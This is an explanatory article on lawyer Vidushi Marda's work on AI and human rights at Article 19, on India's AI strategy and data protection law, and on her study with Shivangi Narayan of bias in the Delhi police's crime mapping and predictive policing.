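# Vidushi Marda's work on AI policy at Article 19 and on India's AI strategy

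## Who is Vidushi Marda, and what approach to AI did she take at Article 19?

Vidushi Marda is an Indian lawyer who studies how automated decisions by governments and companies affect people's rights. For several years she led research on machine learning at Article 19, a free-expression organisation based in London. Her main publications from that period are a 2018 paper on India's AI policy, a 2020 study with Shivangi Narayan of the Delhi police's crime mapping, and "Emotional Entanglement", a 2021 report with Shazeda Ahmed that called for a ban on emotion recognition.

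Article 19, founded in 1987, is named after the article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that protects freedom of opinion and expression. According to its *Governance with teeth* (2019), it works on the freedom to speak and the freedom to know, which means the right to demand information from people in power. AI affects both. Platforms use it to choose which posts people see and which to remove, and people often cannot find out that a system has judged them. The organisation gives an example from Myanmar. Before the military attacks on the Rohingya escalated in 2017, local activists gathered evidence that Facebook was automatically censoring a slur for Rohingya Muslims. The filter ignored context, so it removed posts discussing the slur and how to counter hate speech, while users who wanted to insult someone just changed the spelling.

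### Career

Marda earned a law degree at Christ University in India, then worked on network neutrality, access to knowledge, big data and privacy at the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation. She came to Article 19 through a 2017-18 fellowship to work on AI ethics at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the engineering body behind the Wi-Fi standard, according to the Centre's announcement, *Vidushi Marda selected for Internet of Rights Fellowship*. The IEEE was drafting "Ethically Aligned Design", and she planned to work with its committees on general principles, law and the use of AI in public services. Article 19 criticised voluntary ethics projects of this kind two years later.

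After the fellowship she became a digital programme officer at Article 19 and was the primary author of *Privacy and Freedom of Expression in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which the organisation published with Privacy International in 2018. She rose to senior programme officer, leading research and engagement on the human rights implications of machine learning, according to the Social Science Research Council's profile, *Vidushi Marda*. At the same time she was a research associate at DATACTIVE, a University of Amsterdam project, and an analyst at Carnegie India, where she studied police use of new technology. The Carnegie Endowment's profile, *Vidushi Marda*, lists her as a former analyst. None of these profiles gives dates for the Carnegie post or her departure from Article 19. The most recent of them, Data & Society's *Vidushi Marda*, describes her as an independent lawyer and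 co-executive director of REAL ML, a network of researchers and campaigners.

Her biographies also say that India's Supreme Court cited her work in a historic ruling on the right to privacy, and that a House of Lords committee on AI cited it too. The ruling is presumably *Puttaswamy v Union of India*, in which nine judges held unanimously on 24 August 2017 that the constitution protects privacy (Tomlinson 2017, *Case Law, India*). The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published its main report, *AI in the UK*, in 2018. But the biographies do not identify which of her writings the judges or peers cited, or for what point, so the claim rests on them alone. Even a confirmed citation would be weak evidence of influence, since courts and committees cite plenty of work merely as background.

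### Machine learning and the three tests

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from example data instead of following rules written by hand, as older programs did. A bank automating its lending, for example, can give a program records of past borrowers that show who repaid. The program finds patterns associated with repayment and uses them to score new applicants.

In an interview with Dean Jackson for *Forum Q&A*, a National Endowment for Democracy series, Marda described AI as the use of large amounts of data to make statistical inferences. She pointed out that the technique is decades old, but that the supply of data and the price of computing have changed. In her account, people first decide what the system should look for, then collect the data, and only then fit a statistical model. A government that monitors the public mood on social media has to specify what the program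 searches for, such as a name or a religion. People who know about the monitoring become careful about what they post.

Inference creates a separate privacy problem, because a company can use data that a person shared freely to derive something the person never disclosed. Marda's example was software that supposedly predicts mood from the way someone types. That guess could end up in an insurance or credit assessment without the person knowing. Indian law at the time had a provision on leaks of "sensitive personal data", but Marda argued that such safeguards do little when a system can work out sensitive facts from public ones.

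She also complained to Jackson that debates about AI and democracy tend to assume that the techniques work and will be used. She wanted people to ask first whether a technique should be used at all.

Human rights law has a method for answering that question, and Marda's later work relies on it. Governments may limit rights such as privacy and free expression, but only if the limit passes tests of legality, necessity and proportionality. It must rest on a law that people can read and understand, be needed for a legitimate aim such as public safety, and restrict the right no more than that aim justifies. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty in the area, sets out the legality and necessity tests for free expression, and UN bodies treat proportionality as part of necessity. The lead judgment in *Puttaswamy* set out much the same tests in India.

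Suppose a city's police want to scan faces at a demonstration to find people wanted for violent crimes. Legality requires a law that authorises this use and limits it, and a general power to keep order would be a poor substitute. Catching violent suspects is a legitimate aim, but to establish necessity, the police would also have to show that the system helps to catch them and that something less intrusive, such as officers with photographs, would not work. Proportionality requires weighing the likely arrests against the harm of scanning everyone in the crowd, including people who will stay at home next time because of it. Better accuracy would help the police to show necessity but not legality, and even a flawless system could be disproportionate.

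### The argument of *Governance with teeth*

*Governance with teeth*, from April 2019, sets out why Article 19 wanted human rights law at the centre of AI governance. It credits no individual on its title page or in its front matter. It cites a 2017 paper by Marda on transparency, but the argument is the organisation's, not hers alone.

When Article 19 assessed AI ethics codes, at least 25 countries had published national AI strategies, and companies and engineering societies had issued lists of principles. Article 19 accepted that such codes help people in different countries and sectors agree on what AI should be for. Its main complaint was that nobody can enforce them. Most are vaguely worded and have no independent oversight, and they don't require companies to report whether they have complied. Someone harmed by a company's breach of its own code has no recourse.

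The leading example was Google, whose employees had protested against Project Maven, a partnership with the US Department of Defense that used AI to improve drone targeting. Google responded with AI principles and a pledge not to build certain technologies, but it did not disclose how far the principles shaped its work. Some months later it appointed an ethics board, some of whose members had records that conflicted with those principles, and dissolved it within days after another outcry. Facebook backed an ethics institute in Munich and helped found the Partnership on AI, a forum for industry and civil society, while researchers were finding that Facebook's advertising system discriminated by gender and race.

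These cases show that a company can have a code and behave badly, but they can't show that codes have no effect, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without them. The report also cites a more relevant experiment by McNamara and colleagues, in which telling software engineers to consider their profession's code of ethics had no "observed effect". This is decent evidence against codes that rely on goodwill, but it leaves open whether codes with penalties would do better, which Article 19's position depends on.

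The report also objects to who writes the codes. Industry was heavily represented on the European Commission's expert group on AI, and the group's final guidelines left out some principles that an earlier draft had treated as non-negotiable. India's AI task force had no civil society members. Article 19 suspected that some companies were using ethics to delay regulation, a practice the scholar Ben Wagner has called "ethics washing".

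The report was less critical of FAT initiatives, the research and industry efforts on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. Researchers in this field define fairness precisely enough to test a system against it, but meeting one definition can mean failing another or losing some accuracy. Article 19's deeper objection was that a fairness measure describes a system's outputs without settling who owes fairness to whom. Campaigners had been pressing IBM and Amazon to make facial recognition equally accurate across racial groups. A system could meet that standard and still threaten privacy, and groups with a long history of police surveillance could still bear the heaviest burden. For predictive policing tools, which use data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it, Article 19 asked who could demand an explanation and which authority would have to give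 one.

New York City's task force on automated decision systems is probably the best evidence in the report. Its members included leading AI researchers, and it had adopted principles of equity, fairness and accountability. But a year after its creation it still could not do its job, because it had no legal authority to investigate the systems the city was using.

According to Article 19, human rights law fills these gaps by identifying rights holders, the people a system affects, and duty bearers, the governments or companies that deploy it. Courts and other bodies can order a remedy, and decades of case law address what to do when rights conflict, whereas ethics codes mostly just list principles. Human rights law also covers the process as well as the result, so a developer would have to consider rights from the design stage onward. Under the European Union's data protection law, for example,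 a person subject to certain automated decisions can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the outcome.

The report does not claim that law can replace the other two approaches. It calls on human rights advocates to learn more about technical limits, including the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, and acknowledges that ethical principles can set a higher standard than the legal minimum.

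### Companies and slow courts

An obvious objection is that human rights law was built to restrain states, while private companies develop most AI. Indian constitutional law illustrates the difficulty. In his separate opinion in the privacy case, *Justice K S Puttaswamy (Retd.) versus Union of India*, Bobde (2017) explained that privacy is both a fundamental right and a common law right, with identical content. A citizen can claim a breach of a fundamental right if the state intrudes, but has to bring an ordinary action in an ordinary court if a private party does the same thing. Someone challenging a police database on constitutional grounds therefore has a more direct route than a borrower turned down by a private lender's algorithm.

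Article 19's answer relies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which set out what states must do to protect people from corporate abuses and what companies should do to respect rights. This is only a partial answer, because the Principles are not a treaty and create no new legal obligations for companies. Article 19's first recommendation to industry is to "affirm their commitment" to the Principles, which looks a lot like the voluntary promises it criticises earlier in the report. The Principles are more detailed than most ethics codes, which is an advantage, but enforcement would have to come from national legislation.

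The argument is much stronger when a government buys or commissions a system. The state keeps its own obligations no matter who wrote the software, and Article 19 is right that a contractor's ethics policy is no substitute for them.

The courts also moved slowly. The petition in *Puttaswamy* dates from 2012 and challenged Aadhaar, India's biometric identity database. In August 2015 the judges asked a larger bench to decide first whether Indians had a constitutional right to privacy at all. The case then went into "cold storage", in the words of SCL's *India*, until July 2017. The petitioners won on that question in August, but the court had yet to hear the challenge to Aadhaar itself, which the government had kept building.

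Before *Governance with teeth* came out, Marda had conceded to Jackson that technology moves faster than law and that society would never keep up through court rulings and fines alone. She wanted respect for human rights built into the design of systems, partly through work in standards bodies such as the IEEE. The report similarly calls for human rights impact assessments and continuous audits, which could catch some problems before anyone has to sue. It also urges states to set up the "infrastructure and resources" for remedies, which implies that many lack them, but it offers nothing specific on delay in the courts. Marda has since taken part in advocacy on the EU's AI Act, which places duties directly on companies. Legislation of that kind does more to meet both objections than the Guiding Principles do.

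### REAL ML

A rights claim also needs facts, and these are often missing. Marda told Jackson that whenever civil society groups met governments or companies, one of the first problems to come up was a lack of evidence about how anyone was using AI. REAL ML, short for Research, Engagement, Advocacy and Lived Experience in Machine Learning, is partly an attempt to fix this. It brings together data scientists, journalists, policy specialists and others who document harms from technology, and helps them to turn research on algorithmic accountability into practical action. Algorithmic accountability means making those who build or use automated systems answer for the effects. (A 2022 research tool with the same name, which helps authors to state the limitations of their machine learning papers, is a different thing.)

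The network's main event is an annual workshop, first held in 2019, while Marda was at Article 19. Code for Science and Society, a US non-profit that became REAL ML's fiscal sponsor, names Marda and Anna Bacciarelli as its co-executive directors. Bacciarelli's role in the founding is clearer than Marda's. "We founded REAL ML", Bacciarelli said in the sponsor's announcement, and her Human Rights Watch staff profile says that she co-founded the network and runs it. Marda's own profiles list her first as a steering committee member and later as co-director, but don't call her a founder.

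The MacArthur Foundation, the Ford Foundation, Mozilla and the Open Society Foundations have funded REAL ML. The Ford Foundation's *Core support for REAL ML workshop* records a grant of $50,000 for October 2022 to September 2023. The MacArthur Foundation paid for a virtual workshop in December 2022, where participants worked on live projects, and for an event on generative AI. It has also given flexible support. There is little record of more recent activity. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *REAL ML*, a directory entry last modified in April 2026, lists the organisation as active but mentions no workshop or publication from 2025 or 2026.

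## What did Marda say India's AI policy was missing?

Marda's main complaint in 2018 was that the Indian government was choosing where to use AI before dealing with the technology's weaknesses. She made the argument in *Artificial intelligence policy in India*, an article for a special issue of *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* on governing AI. She wrote it partly to influence ministries, which were still working out their plans.

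### The National Strategy

Several parts of the government were working on AI at the same time. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology set up four committees in February 2018 to draft a policy framework. In March, a task force under the Ministry of Commerce and Industry reported on how AI could benefit the economy and gave some attention to ethics, according to a summary by the Centre for Internet and Society.

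The most important document was the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, a discussion paper that NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published on 4 June under the slogan "AI for All". NITI Aayog wanted AI to raise economic growth and to help people who had not benefited from growth. It also wanted India to become a "garage" where companies could build and test systems for use in other emerging economies.

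In the paper, NITI Aayog chose five sectors: healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and transport. It thought private companies alone would not bring AI into these areas, according to SFLC.in's *Healthcare, Education, Smart Cities and Transportation Identified as Key Sectors*. It regarded AI as a "once-in-a-generation phenomenon" with effects too large to leave to the market, according to *Reflections on the human role in AI policy formulations*, a comparison of national strategies. Amitabh Kant, then NITI Aayog's chief executive, wrote that the paper deliberately left out costs and details of execution, which needed wider consultation.

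The strategy did recommend safeguards, including a data protection law, privacy and ethics guidelines for each sector, and ethics councils at new AI research centres. It was more tentative about bias. It suggested finding the biases in a system, assessing their effects and then reducing them, one use at a time, and acknowledged that this approach was reactive. Marda's complaint therefore fits what NITI Aayog wrote about bias better than what it wrote about privacy, where it wanted a law. Other critics were fairly positive about the strategy. The Centre for Internet and Society's *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper* called it a well-researched roadmap and listed parts that needed strengthening.

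### Data, model and application

Marda argues that policymakers should examine the technical limits of AI while they are making policy, and that the social and ethical problems that follow from those limits should help decide the policy's goals. The second requirement is more demanding. A health ministry could meet the first by adding a paragraph on bias to a plan for automated diagnosis, but if the software works badly for rural patients, meeting the second might mean dropping the plan and spending the money on clinics.

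She organised the inquiry around three stages of machine learning: collecting the data, training a model on it, and applying the model to people. In her introduction to *Global Information Society Watch 2019*, a collection of country reports on AI and human rights, she cited the 2018 article in support of studying how people design and develop a system as well as how they use it. She also listed questions to ask.

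Marda asked what data a system learns from and whom that data represents. A program treats its training data as the truth, but the data comes from an unequal world, and institutions watch some groups more closely than others. One of her examples was an Amazon recruiting tool that learned from the company's past successful candidates and so put women at a disadvantage.

She also asked who designs a system, what incentives and assumptions guide them, and who can inspect the result. Some models are too opaque for anyone to explain, and others rely on correlations that make no sense to an outsider.

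At the application stage, the model's output reaches a society that may be very different from the one its designers had in mind. Marda pointed out that large companies, mostly American and increasingly Chinese, build many of the systems that poorer countries receive as pilot projects or development aid. She also objected to treating the global South as a single place. By her reasoning, a system that worked in Nairobi would still need testing in Bihar, and probably separate testing in Kerala.

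Credit scoring, an example that does not come from Marda's article, shows how the stages connect. IT for Change's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in the Finance Sector in India* (2019) cites an estimate that scoring based only on repayment records shuts out 90% of creditworthy people, so some lenders use social media, app payments, call logs and location instead. Suppose an Indian lender wants to serve people who have never had a formal loan. It trains a program on past customers who gave it access to their phones, and the program learns which habits go with repayment.

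The first problem is that the data on those customers leaves out people without smartphones. Some women share a phone with a husband or son, so the call log describes a household rather than a single borrower. Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed researchers and activists in India for *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), and many respondents described data missing because of class, gender or caste. Sambasivan and colleagues also point out that statistical methods for fairness rely on the unstated assumption that each record belongs to one person.

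Then the lender has to choose what to predict, say a payment more than 90 days late, and test the program. It might test 1,000 customers, of whom 900 have their own phone and 100 share one. If the program misjudges 5% of the first group (45 people) and 30% of the second (30 people), its overall error rate is 7.5%, which looks respectable. The lender will discover that the program misjudges people with shared phones six times as often only if it checks the two groups separately, which requires a record of who shares a phone. Where people of one caste or religion live mostly on the same streets, location data can also lead the program to penalise them, even if it never receives their caste or religion.

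Finally, when the lender uses the scores, it has to decide whether a loan officer can overrule them and whether rejected applicants learn that their phone data counted against them. Marda had raised a similar case with Jackson in 2018, asking whether someone who uses Facebook one day and applies for a loan the next would get any explanation of how their Facebook use had affected their application. Publishing the program's code would not answer that, so she also wanted "transparency of application", meaning that people know when a system is judging them.

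The lender also never finds out which of its rejections were mistakes, because people who are refused a loan can't show that they would have repaid it. The next version of the program is then trained on the same narrow group of customers. This is probably the best reason for Marda's insistence on asking early, since waiting for evidence of harm can fail when the system prevents that evidence from appearing.

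But early review has limits too. The lender might not think of shared phones until it has run a trial, and a ministry writing a national strategy is even further from such details. The argument works best as a demand for small trials, with separate results for different groups and someone with the authority to stop. The names of the three stages also leave out the earlier decision about what problem to solve and whether AI is a sensible way to solve it. Marda clearly cared about this decision, and she asks in her 2019 introduction who gets to define the problem, but an official who only worked through the stages in order could miss it.

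### The 2020 essay

In July 2020, the Indian magazine Seminar published Marda (2020) in *India and Global Artificial Intelligence Governance*. Marda judged that Indian policy treated AI mainly as a tool for growth, and wrote that ethics and human rights appeared "as an afterthought or formality at best". She did credit the National Strategy for its attention to inclusion. By then, governments around the world had issued at least 50 AI strategy documents. In India, NITI Aayog had won approval for a budget of 7,500 crore rupees (75 billion) to promote and oversee AI, and had entered a dispute over authority with the electronics ministry, which asked the finance ministry to intervene.

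India had no data protection law at the time. A draft bill contained sensible principles, such as limits on why an organisation could collect data. But it also let the government exempt its own agencies from every protection, subject to procedures and oversight from the agency concerned. Another clause required organisations to store "critical" data only in India, partly so that Indian companies and researchers could use it to build AI. The finance ministry had described personal data held by the government as a public good once officials had anonymised it. Marda thought this put far too much trust in anonymisation.

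Her main example in the Seminar essay was the Automated Facial Recognition System, which the Home Ministry announced in July 2019. It was meant to take images from CCTV, newspapers and police raids and match them against national crime records. When the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, challenged the plan in a legal notice, the ministry cited a 2009 Cabinet note as the system's legal basis. Marda answered that such a note is at best a procedural document. She concluded that the system failed the Supreme Court's privacy test from *Puttaswamy*.

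Marda states this conclusion in the essay without working through each part of the test. The missing legal basis is her strongest point, and it doesn't depend on how well the software works. She also relied on "overwhelming evidence" that facial recognition was unreliable. That argument is weaker now because the best systems have become much more accurate since 2020, though poor CCTV images remain harder to match.

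She also complained that the government had shut out civil society. Industry, officials and sometimes engineers made the decisions, and everyone else could at most respond to a consultation. She wanted a deliberate strategy covering design, standards and deployment, with more groups involved.

### What India did afterwards

In July 2020 NITI Aayog circulated a working document on responsible AI. The Centre for Internet and Society welcomed its acknowledgement that responsible AI has to meet constitutional obligations, but asked for a framework that people could act on. NITI Aayog's final approach document (2021) set out principles that included equality, privacy, transparency and accountability. This partly met Marda's 2018 demand, since a central policy body was now discussing the failures of AI systems as a policy issue. But the principles were voluntary, so no agency had to drop or redesign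 a project because of them.

Participation improved a little. NITI Aayog acknowledged help from Google India, a Microsoft employee, people from the IEEE, several academics and the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, an independent Indian think tank. The World Economic Forum was its official partner. Groups such as the Centre for Internet and Society could send comments, but Marda had found a similar role inadequate.

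India also passed a data protection law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. Organisations must generally get consent before they use someone's data and must explain how and why they will use it, according to the University of Essex's *Essex Artificial Intelligence Policy Observatory for the World of Work*. The government issued the detailed rules only in November 2025 and allowed 18 months for the main duties. On that timetable, most of the law's protections will start in May 2027, nine years after the National Strategy recommended such a law.

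The Act is further from Marda's position on state powers than the draft she criticised. It lets the central government exempt any state body it names, on grounds such as national security and public order, without the procedures and oversight that the draft had at least mentioned. It also does not give police facial recognition the specific legal basis she had found missing.

The Act does little about inference either. Unlike earlier drafts, it has no special category for sensitive data, and *Ethical-legal implications of AI-powered healthcare in critical perspective* criticises it for leaving health data without extra protection. Marda might have minded this less than most, since she thought inference made such categories a weak protection anyway. Her concern is more relevant to the Act's exclusion of personal data that people have made public themselves, which such programs often use to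 draw their conclusions.

The electronics ministry released the India AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. They effectively replaced the 2018 strategy, according to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2026), a Washington-based research group. The group describes India's overall position as largely favouring self-regulation. The ministry saw no need for a separate AI law at that point, but it proposed a review of existing laws to find gaps, a way of assessing risks under Indian conditions, and a national database of AI incidents. The risk assessments are close to what Marda wanted in 2018. An incident database is useful, but it records harm after it has happened and will miss people like the rejected borrowers, who may not know that a program was involved.

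India still has no law on algorithmic accountability. Vipra's *Towards AI sovereignty* lists this gap among the main weaknesses of the country's AI policy.

Finance has gone furthest. The Reserve Bank of India, which regulates banks, published a framework for responsible AI in 2025, and the ministry borrowed its seven guiding principles for the national guidelines. In 2026 the Reserve Bank drafted guidance on data governance and on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty or misused model. *Data and Digital Credit* (2026), an August white paper by the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas & Co., lists both as drafts. The subjects of the two drafts correspond to the first two of Marda's stages.

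There is no evidence that she caused any of these changes. Other people were making similar criticisms at the time. Chatham House's *The Problem With India's 'AI for All' Strategy* (2019), for example, warned that AI could deepen inequality and concentrate power. Regulators abroad were also writing rules that Indian officials could study.

### Does India need rules specific to AI?

Lee-Makiyama, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2024) argue that it may not. Their policy brief for ECIPE, a trade policy think tank in Brussels, starts from India's large exports of services and consultancy. They argue that Indian firms will lose their position in the world market unless they adopt AI, and that competitiveness depends on using it across the whole country. India already has laws on competition, corporate liability, free speech and public order, and officials can reinterpret them for AI. They think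 this avoids overlapping liability without leaving gaps.

Marda agreed with part of this. In her 2020 essay she rejected the idea that AI operates in a legal vacuum, and wrote that existing laws "can and must" apply. She wanted to know how far those laws reach and where they need to change. The remaining disagreement is about whether the gaps in them are serious.

The credit case suggests that existing law has gaps. If a lender rejects a woman because she shares a phone, she would have trouble finding a legal claim. India's constitutional guarantees of equality mainly bind the state, and the country has no general statute against discrimination by private businesses. The data protection act gives her no right to contest an automated decision. The ECIPE brief names discriminatory decisions by algorithms as a concern, but discrimination isn't among the areas of law in its summary. *AI ethics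 in Indian healthcare*, a review of Indian and international guidance, also found a patchwork of guidance with significant gaps and called for enforceable rules suited to local conditions.

None of this means India needs one large AI statute. The Reserve Bank could require lenders to test their models on different groups and explain rejections, and it knows far more about lending than a new AI regulator would. The Regulatory Review's *Why India Needs a Concrete AI Policy Framework* prefers a comprehensive approach that would cover privacy, safety and cybersecurity together. That would help in sectors without a strong regulator, where a sector-by-sector approach is weak. Officials have already considered special treatment for AI when industry needed it. A report from the government's industry department suggested giving AI companies access to copyrighted works in return for compensating the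 owners.

A better objection to Marda's position is that caution could delay useful systems. If the estimate that IT for Change cites is even roughly right, a great many creditworthy people cannot borrow, and a flawed scoring system might still serve more of them than the present one does. A slow approval process would hurt those people, and it would be harder on small lenders than on large ones. Marda told Jackson that imperfect models can defeat their developers' own objectives, which is true of some systems but doesn't show that caution does no harm. Neither she nor the ECIPE brief measures how much adoption such checks would prevent. Testing a model on separate groups before launch would probably cost little compared with building it, but requiring a licence for every system could be expensive.

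The growth argument also has very little to do with the state's exemptions. Indian software firms can sell abroad whether or not the police have to follow data protection law at home, and someone a police camera misidentifies can't switch to a competitor.

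## What did the study of crime mapping in Delhi find?

Marda and Shivangi Narayan, then a doctoral student at Jawaharlal Nehru University, found that the Delhi police's crime records depended on a series of personal judgments, many of them affected by assumptions about class, religion and gender. They argued that software built on those records would reflect the same judgments. They presented the study, *Data in New Delhi's Predictive Policing System*, at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in January 2020. The study examined how the police made their data, which is the first stage in Marda's 2018 framework, but did not test the accuracy of a working model.

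### CMAPS and the handmade maps

The Delhi police and a research institute of India's space agency began developing CMAPS, the Crime Mapping, Analytics and Predictive System, in 2015. It was designed as a web application for every police station in the city, according to SFLC.in's *Tracing The Rise of Predictive Policing in India*. Officers would use it to see live maps of crime hotspots, study patterns of criminal behaviour and analyse suspects. Its data would come from calls to the emergency number 100, older crime maps and a national database that connects police stations.

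The police already had a Digital Mapping Division, whose staff made hotspot maps by hand. Marda said in Analytics India Magazine's *In Conversation With Vidushi Marda, Senior Programme Officer at ARTICLE-19* that systems like CMAPS would be built on this work. The two researchers could therefore study the basis for CMAPS without seeing CMAPS itself.

Marda and Narayan had hoped to get access to datasets, models and outcomes. After spending time inside the police, they decided they first needed to study how staff created the data and what staff took for granted. During her 2017 fieldwork, which she described in The Polis Project's *Predictive policing and the construction of the criminal*, Narayan talked to officers, call takers at the emergency centre and the company that supplied the mapping software.

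This method can reveal things that a dataset wouldn't show, such as a call taker's low opinion of callers from slums. But it can't determine how many calls the staff misclassified, or whether the errors were large enough to move a hotspot.

In *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, Marda and Narayan made a general case for using ethnographic methods in AI research. In *Key points for an ethnography of AI* (2024), some anthropologists welcome the interest in such methods but warn that findings can be distorted if researchers don't engage with a field site in the ways ethnography requires. A few interviews added to a technical audit would probably not be enough.

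### From a phone call to a point on the map

If a woman in an informal settlement has her bag snatched, she first has to decide whether to call the police. Call takers told Narayan that only the poor called 100, not people in "posh areas".

Next, the call taker decides what kind of event the caller is describing and how seriously to take it. Officers told Narayan that callers exaggerate. One said that people who report losing a wallet always claim it held a lot of cash. Marda said that staff took calls from poorer people less seriously than calls from affluent areas. A woman reporting sexual harassment would face further doubts based on whether she was out with a male friend or what she was wearing.

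The call taker also has to record where the crime happened. The police's location database did not handle addresses well if they didn't follow a standard format, such as those in temporary settlements, so a crime could be mapped to the wrong place.

*Predictive Hotspot Mapping for Data-driven Crime Prediction* (Sriram, Sinha and Choudhary, 2026) describes how the police then respond. A patrol vehicle goes to the scene, and its crew judges whether a crime took place. Sometimes the crew cannot find the caller. If it finds her and believes her, it passes the case to the local police station, where she can file a formal complaint, known as a First Information Report. Many victims decide that filing one isn't worth the time. According to police sources, fewer than 15% of emergency calls about street crime end in a formal complaint.

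Finally, the mapping staff choose which offences to plot. Marda said they treated some as worth including and others as things that could be forgotten or negotiated away. A dot on the finished map doesn't show how many people had to believe the caller before the offence was plotted. Narayan noted that the maps also used the same colours and icons for rich and poor areas, which removed more context.

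### Three kinds of bias

Marda and Narayan identified historical, representational and measurement bias in the police data.

Historical bias means that data carry past discrimination forward, even if staff enter every item correctly. Delhi police stations keep registers of "habitual offenders" and "bad characters", and Dalit and Muslim men from slums are over-represented in them. (Dalits are the communities that the caste system treated as untouchable.) The British colonial administration classified some tribes as criminal by birth, and an essay from the AI Now Institute argues that colonial ideas about caste still shape police records. Officers also told Narayan that they watched boys from humble backgrounds who turned up with a new bike or expensive clothes, which makes those boys more likely to end up in a record.

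Representational bias means some groups appear in the data more or less often than they should. If wealthy residents rarely call 100, as the call takers believed, a map made from those calls will leave out much of the crime in their neighbourhoods.

Measurement bias is a gap between what the police want to measure and what they record. The unreliable location database creates such a gap, and so does a call taker who assumes that slum residents are always fighting with each other and so files a robbery as a quarrel.

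These biases can have opposite effects. Heavy use of the emergency number adds dots to poor areas, while disbelief and bad addresses remove some. The study is good evidence that the records are unreliable, but it doesn't establish whether the map as a whole makes poor areas look more or less dangerous than they are.

In a conversation with Narayan, one officer blamed rising crime on "Muslim areas" and brought out recent maps. When she pointed out that those areas looked free of crime on the maps, the officer replied that the residents went elsewhere to steal. In Narayan's account, officers treated such results as aberrations, but took even a small increase in those areas as confirmation of what they already believed.

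### Two areas with equal crime

Unequal recording can distort a crime map. In a hypothetical example, Northside and Southside each have 100 thefts a month, but the police record 40 in Northside and only 20 in Southside, because people in Southside call less often or officers believe them less. Northside then looks twice as dangerous on the map.

The police have six patrols, and each produces five extra records a month because officers on the street take complaints that nobody would have phoned in. If all six go to Northside, its records rise to 70 while Southside's stay at 20. The number of thefts hasn't changed in either area, but the police now have what seems like strong evidence that they chose correctly. The mistake is hard to undo. Even if thefts in Southside tripled to 300, the police would record only 60 of them, and Northside would still get every patrol.

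The result depends on how the police use the map. If they divided the patrols in proportion to the records, sending four to Northside and two to Southside, next month's records would be 60 and 30. The original error would persist, but Northside's share would not grow. *FairSense* (2025), a paper on the long-term fairness of machine learning systems, models a police force that sends more officers to the 50 locations with the highest forecasts, which is closer to the first rule.

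The example also assumes that patrols don't deter thieves. If they do, thefts in Northside would fall and the loop would weaken, though Southside would still go without protection.

### Should the police abandon prediction?

Marda told Analytics India Magazine that predictive policing was not worth trying to optimise, and that the police should "abandon the idea" and adopt more thoughtful practices. Her main reason was that it relies on past records to forecast crime, and research in India and elsewhere has found those records inaccurate and skewed. She also thought machine learning was generally a poor fit for complex social problems.

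Flawed data aren't enough to justify that conclusion. She also needs a reason to think the flaws can't be fixed, or that the police would do better without the software.

The paper by Sriram and colleagues is a useful test because they worked with the Delhi police and one of them is a retired police officer. They studied snatching and robbery using emergency calls from October 2019 to March 2021 instead of formal complaints. This was an improvement because it avoids the step at which more than 85% of street crime reports drop out. Victims of these crimes also tend to call straight away, so the records are probably better than those for harassment or domestic violence.

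Their method, kernel density estimation, places a small hill on the map at the site of each past crime and adds the hills together. Places close to many past crimes end up with the highest totals. Their version also takes account of the time of day and gives each past week its own weight:

f(s, t) = Σᵢ (wᵢ / nᵢ) Σⱼ K(s − xᵢⱼ, t − tᵢⱼ)

Here f is the predicted density of crime at place s and time t, wᵢ is the weight for week i, nᵢ is the number of calls that week, K is the hill around each call, and xᵢⱼ and tᵢⱼ are the call's place and time. The model estimates the weights from the data and widens or narrows the hills depending on the density of past calls in the area. The researchers calculate the density of crime for 36,263 squares, each about 200 metres across.

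They score a forecast by ranking the squares and counting how many of the next week's calls come from the top of the list. With a simple map based on the previous year's calls, 76% of one week's late-evening calls came from the top-ranked 20% of the city, but that area is about 290 square kilometres, which is a lot to patrol. The full model, which also uses crimes at other times of day, was more accurate than maps based on location alone.

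The score measures how well the model predicts recorded calls, so it doesn't detect bias in recording. A square where victims don't phone counts as crime-free in both the forecast and the test. In the invented example, a model that always chose Northside would correctly locate two-thirds of the recorded thefts but only half of all thefts. The Delhi data also lacked socio-economic information, so the researchers could not compare how well the model worked in rich and poor areas.

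They want to add such information. It could help find places where people under-report crime, but it could also lead a model to treat poverty as a sign of crime. Narayan found that the police and their mapping company already wanted socio-economic data for roughly that purpose.

The researchers also propose letting patrol officers mark places where they expect crime. Officers know about broken street lights and new bus stops before these affect the records, but some of the officers Narayan met would presumably have marked Muslim neighbourhoods. The model would estimate how much weight to give the marks, which offers some protection. However, the researchers tested the idea with simulated marks, so nobody knows how real ones would perform.

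Better methods may reduce some of these problems. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) notes that earlier remedies were tailored to feedback loops from arrest data, which police activity generates, and looks for a method that works with any data source. Emergency calls are less exposed to this loop than arrests. But *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) warns that hotspot systems remain sensitive to differences in reporting even when they use only crimes that the public reported. To correct for those differences in Delhi, the police would need an independent estimate of crime, for example from a survey that asked households which crimes they had experienced and whether they had called the police.

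Police have to decide where to patrol, with or without forecasts. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compared predictive policing with ordinary hotspot policing in a simulation of Baltimore. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate, although it amplified bias faster in most scenarios. If that holds in Delhi, dropping the forecasts and keeping the handmade maps could make policing worse. Relying on officers' instincts could be worse still, given what they told Narayan. Sriram and colleagues also found that the police wrongly regarded some temples, markets and metro stations as dangerous and left several dangerous places off their usual list.

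Marda's conclusion is strongest for predictions about people. CMAPS was meant to analyse suspects, and the registers that label them are based on police suspicion. For forecasts of where snatching will happen, the study supports pausing them until someone measures the recording gap, but not ending them permanently.

### Predictive policing in 2025 and 2026

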